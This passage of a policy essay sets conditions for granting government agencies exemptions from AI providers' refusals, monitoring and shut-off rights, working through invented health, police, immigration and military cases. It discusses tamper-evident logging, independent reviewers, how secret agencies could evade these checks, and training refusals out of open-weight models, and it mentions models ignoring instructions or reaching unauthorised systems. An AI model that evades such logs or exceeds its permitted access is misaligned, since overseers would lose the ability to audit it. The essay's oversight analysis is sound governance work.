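Most proposals from writers on AI answer only part of this question. Woodward and Rogoyski want states to pass laws specifying which uses of the most capable models need state oversight, and to build institutions that can punish organisations for breaking the rules. This would help address misuse by a government agency only if the law counted agencies among those organisations.

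*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) separates three decisions that contracts tend to combine: who may release a dangerous capability, who may authorise a particular action with it, and what evidence must be kept. The paper is about businesses, but the division suits a police force. The provider decides whether to supply a model that writes exploits, a commander decides whether to use it on a suspect's laptop, and both need a record that a court can check later.

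*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a provider can narrow what an army is able to decide by changing its policies or by updating or withdrawing a model, and proposes that armies keep their models replaceable. This would also help providers. If an army can switch models in a day, a provider that objects to a use can leave without endangering anyone.

### Eight conditions

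These standards and the abuses they respond to suggest eight conditions for an exemption. The first is a named legal authority. The contract should identify the statute, warrant or order that lets the agency do the specific task, because a contract that requires only "lawful" use would also allow things no legislature considered, such as working out where everyone in a city sleeps. It should also include the date of that authority, so that a later government can't widen the exemption by amending the law. Legal authority is necessary but not sufficient. Italy's surveillance of migrant-rescue activists was lawful but still broke the spyware seller's terms as the press reported them.

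The agency should also show a specific need, ideally with a list of legitimate requests that the ordinary model refused or a classifier blocked. The provider can use the list to identify which safeguard is causing the problem. If a badly tuned classifier blocked 45 of the 50 requests listed, the provider can fix the classifier, and the agency may not need an exemption.

Any remaining need should justify only the narrowest exemption that meets it, in both type and number of people covered. A laboratory whose model won't discuss toxins needs a refusal exemption for its 12 chemists and has no reason to request a monitoring exemption for 3,000 police officers. The Pall Mall code applies a similar limit to export licences.

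The user must not be able to alter the logs. For example, the software can compute a short digital fingerprint of each entry that also depends on the entry before it, and send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every night. If somebody later deletes an entry, an inspector who recomputes the fingerprints will get a different result from the one the outside body holds. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the prompts, so even a secret unit could share it. The server should also stop answering whenever it can't write to the log. Otherwise staff may find a way to use the system without leaving a record, as FBI staff did with the bureau's "filtering" tool.

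Somebody independent of the user has to read the logs. A reviewer who reports to the chief of police can't do much about profiles the chief ordered. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, asked the Pall Mall governments to have somebody check the overseers' work too. The reviewer could be private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that private auditors check AI companies under rules that public authorities set and enforce, as in financial auditing. Part of its reason is to prevent any single institution from controlling all the oversight.

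The reviewer also needs automated flags. Suppose a department sends 20,000 requests a month, of which 40 are for profiles of the 40 protesters in the earlier example, and the reviewer reads a random 1%. The chance of seeing at least one of the 40 is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%,

and the one request the reviewer sees may look harmless by itself. A reviewer who can run the provider's detection software over the whole log, and then open everything an account has done, has a much better chance.

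An exemption should expire unless somebody renews it, because the circumstances that justified it change. An outbreak ends, voters elect a different government, or the provider replaces the model with one that can do far more damage. The State Department advised sellers to repeat their checks before renewing a licence and after political changes in the customer's country. If an exemption would lapse during an emergency, the reviewer could grant a short extension, say 30 days, and record the reason.

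The public should know that the exemption exists, because otherwise outsiders may not know to ask about it. A notice could name the agency, the kind of exemption, the legal authority, the reviewer and the expiry date without mentioning a target or a prompt. Some intelligence services will object that even naming the agency would reveal something to an adversary. They could instead publish the number and kinds of exemptions, as American agencies must already publish how many AI rules they have waived for secret uses.

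Finally, an exemption needs a workable remedy for breach, and cutting off the whole agency is rarely workable. If a provider's only option is to shut down a city's emergency dispatch, it will probably do nothing. The contract should allow smaller steps, such as freezing one account within minutes, or one unit's access after the reviewer agrees. It should also provide a remedy for the people affected. If the reviewer finds the 40 profiles, the department should delete them and notify the 38 people who had only held placards, unless a judge delays the notice to protect an investigation.

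An agency shouldn't have to meet every condition in full for a trivial concession, such as a model no longer refusing to summarise murder reports. The Guiding Principles define the severity of a harm by how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone, and the required paperwork could increase with severity. If the provider keeps monitoring as usual, it also supplies the logs and the outside reviewer, so the agency has to replace them only if it wants an exemption from monitoring.

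### Four invented cases

The table gives one defensible answer for each case, by kind of exemption.

| Case | Use | Refusal | Monitoring | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency studying a pathogen | None needed | Yes, for named virologists | No, but tight control of the logs | No |
| Police unit sorting child-abuse images | Only for identifying victims | Yes, for reading and labelling | Partial: the provider keeps no images | No |
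| Immigration agency scanning social media | No for mass scanning; perhaps for named suspects | No | No | No |
| Military staff on a classified network | Yes, within stated limits | Yes, for military subjects | Yes, if a cleared outsider reviews the logs | Partial: no remote shut-off during operations |

Suppose 15 virologists at a health agency are investigating a new pneumonia and want to know which mutations would let the virus escape the current vaccine. Public-health law gives them the authority to investigate, and they need an exemption because the model refuses their questions. The provider could relax both the trained refusals and the biology classifiers for those 15 accounts until six months after the outbreak ends. Existing vetted-access programmes already do part of this. The provider should keep blocking requests that the investigation doesn't require, such as how to spread the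 virus through a ventilation system.

Logs of answers about vaccine escape are risky to keep, because the same answers could help an attacker. That is a reason to encrypt the logs, delete them soon and let very few people read them, but they are also the only way to catch an unauthorized person using a stolen password. Reasonable people would disagree about whether the model should predict mutations not yet seen in any patient. A health official might say that the agency needs a vaccine ready before such a variant appears. A biosecurity expert might reply that the list of mutations is too dangerous to write down at all.

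A police unit of four officers has seized 600,000 images and needs to find the children in them. At five seconds an image, looking at them all would take about 833 hours, and a child who appears in the last thousand may still be living with the abuser. A model could sort the images by severity and group those taken in the same room. The police have a warrant for the devices, and the exemption from the model's usual refusals can be narrow because the model only has to return labels. The job doesn't require it to generate abusive images or stories, so the ban on generating them should stay absolute.

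The strongest case for a partial monitoring exemption is police use of a model to label images of child abuse. If the provider stored these images as it stores ordinary prompts, it would create another copy of each one, and its reviewers might have to look at them. The log can instead hold a fingerprint of each image, along with the time, the officer, the case number and the model's label. A specialist from another police force could inspect the images themselves when something looks wrong.

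It is harder to decide whether the unit may search the internet for the children's faces. Such a search could find a victim within hours, and few people would object to it. Some would still refuse to allow the tool, because it would find an adult witness or a protester just as quickly. Others would allow it if the system accepted only faces from a registered abuse case and a judge could see every search.

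An immigration agency wants to scan the public posts of 2,000,000 visa holders for signs of violence. Suppose 200 of them are planning an attack and the model classifies 99% of people correctly, whether or not they are dangerous. It flags 198 of the 200, but also 19,998 innocent people, or about 101 for every real case. Such mistakes by a provider's classifier waste reviewers' time, but in this case innocent people could lose a visa or spend weeks in detention, and they may never learn that a model misread a joke.

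Mass scanning therefore fails the need and remedy tests even if a statute permits it, and the provider should keep all its safeguards. A narrower request could pass. For example, if investigators have evidence that 30 named accounts are selling forged visas, a use exemption could let them link those accounts while the provider keeps monitoring and still blocks guesses about anyone's religion or politics.

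Supporters of the wider scan can point out that the posts are public, that an officer could lawfully read any of them, and that elected legislators may have asked for this screening. Opponents can reply that the model, like purchased location records, would give the agency a power that no agency had before. Some would refuse the agency even the 30 accounts if it had recently dismissed the staff who investigate complaints. A European agency that answers to a data-protection authority would have a better claim than an American one.

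Suppose sixty officers on a military staff use a model on an isolated network to plan the evacuation of a port under fire. They need it to discuss weapons, casualties and deception without refusing, so both a use exemption and a refusal exemption make sense. Because the provider can't see the network, the logs should go to a reviewer who has clearance but doesn't answer to the commanders using the model, and an outside body should hold the nightly fingerprints of those logs. The agency should also send the provider a stripped-down report whenever the model ignores an instruction or accesses a system it wasn't supposed to.

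A remote shut-off during the evacuation could kill people, so the contract can bar the provider from doing it. The provider could keep the right to refuse to supply the next version of the model and to end the contract with, for example, 90 days' notice. The reviewer could freeze an individual account at any time. The bans on domestic surveillance should stay, because planning an evacuation doesn't require lifting them.

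People would differ most about targeting. If the staff ask the model to rank 300 targets instead of evacuation routes, some would accept it as long as an officer studies each one. Others would say that a tired officer will approve whatever the model ranks highest, and that no outsider will learn how long the officer looked. People would also disagree about whether anyone the defence ministry pays can be independent of it. A reviewer whom the legislature appoints and only the legislature can dismiss would satisfy more people.

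### Can anyone enforce conditions in secret?

Officials can use secrecy to evade several of these conditions. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes European spyware victims who have spent years in court and got few answers because governments invoked national security. An agency that works in secret could appoint a friendly reviewer, and the public notice would still look correct.

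Conditions that software enforces are harder to evade than promises. A server that answers requests only when it can log them works even in an isolated facility. The renewable licence keys that the State Department recommended could work there too. When a key expires, the software could switch the agency from the more compliant model back to the ordinary one, so that users don't lose access entirely. The agency's administrators control the machines and could eventually remove such a check, but they would have to do it deliberately, and several people would probably know.

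A monitoring exemption isn't justified if no independent person can get clearance to read the logs. On an isolated network, the provider can't do the monitoring itself, so it has to decide whether to deliver the model at all. Before delivery, it can insist on seeing who the reviewer is and what powers they have, but it can insist on very little afterwards.

### Does a company have the competence or the standing?

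When the State Department was drafting its guidance, the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2019) objected that many companies can't properly evaluate whether a foreign agency is likely to violate human rights. A large AI provider can hire lawyers, but even good ones in San Francisco may misjudge what a Polish or Kenyan statute allows.

The conditions reduce how much the company has to judge. It only has to check that the agency has named a law, that an outside reviewer exists and can open the logs, and that the exemption has an end date. A judge or the reviewer then decides doubtful cases, such as whether a particular wiretap is lawful, because they can see the case file and the company can't. This also answers much of the complaint that the company has no standing to oversee the agency, since the company is asking for a public official to do it.

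Paperwork can't remove the need for some judgement. An authoritarian government can cite a statute, appoint a party loyalist as reviewer and renew the exemption every year. The provider must still decide whether the reviewer is independent, and it can consult outside experts, as the Guiding Principles recommend in difficult cases. ITIF wanted the State Department to give companies more help. That is reasonable for sales abroad but less useful when the customer is the US government, because the government would then be advising a company on whether to trust the government.

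### What if the agency goes elsewhere?

An agency that dislikes the conditions can credibly threaten to leave, because it can buy from a rival that sets none, or download an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and train away the refusals. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) interprets the US government's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that governments won't let a private usage policy override their own view of what is lawful. It also cites draft purchasing rules on lawful government use, but the General Services Administration later softened those rules, so governments don't always push in that direction.

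A provider's conditions still have some effect on an agency that leaves. The agency may get a weaker model, and it has to find engineers to run and secure it. It also has to explain to its budget office, and perhaps to a legislature, why it gave up a better product to avoid an outside reviewer. A police chief who wants the 40 profiles may not want to explain that. For an intelligence service with its own data centres and a secret budget, these obstacles are probably too small to matter.

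The provider also avoids helping with the abuse, as it should under the Guiding Principles, whatever its competitors do. This has some value, but it doesn't protect a protester whom the police profile with another provider's model.

The conditions achieve much more when a law or purchasing rule imposes them on the agency, because they then no longer depend on the supplier. An agency running an open-weight model has no provider to exempt it, but it can still be required to have a named legal authority, keep logs that its staff can't alter, answer to an outside reviewer, publish a notice and delete what it shouldn't have made. A court or the reviewer, rather than a provider, would order it to stop. The White House's rules on high-impact AI already apply based on how the AI is used, not who sells it. The Pall Mall code shows the gap left when rules depend on the supplier, since it doesn't cover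 hacking tools that governments write themselves.

A city council could, without waiting for a national law, require the police to log every request to any language model, whether the department rents the model or runs it on its own servers, and give the city auditor the right to read the log. An analyst could avoid the logging by downloading a model onto a personal laptop, but would be breaking the rule alone, without the department's databases or protection.
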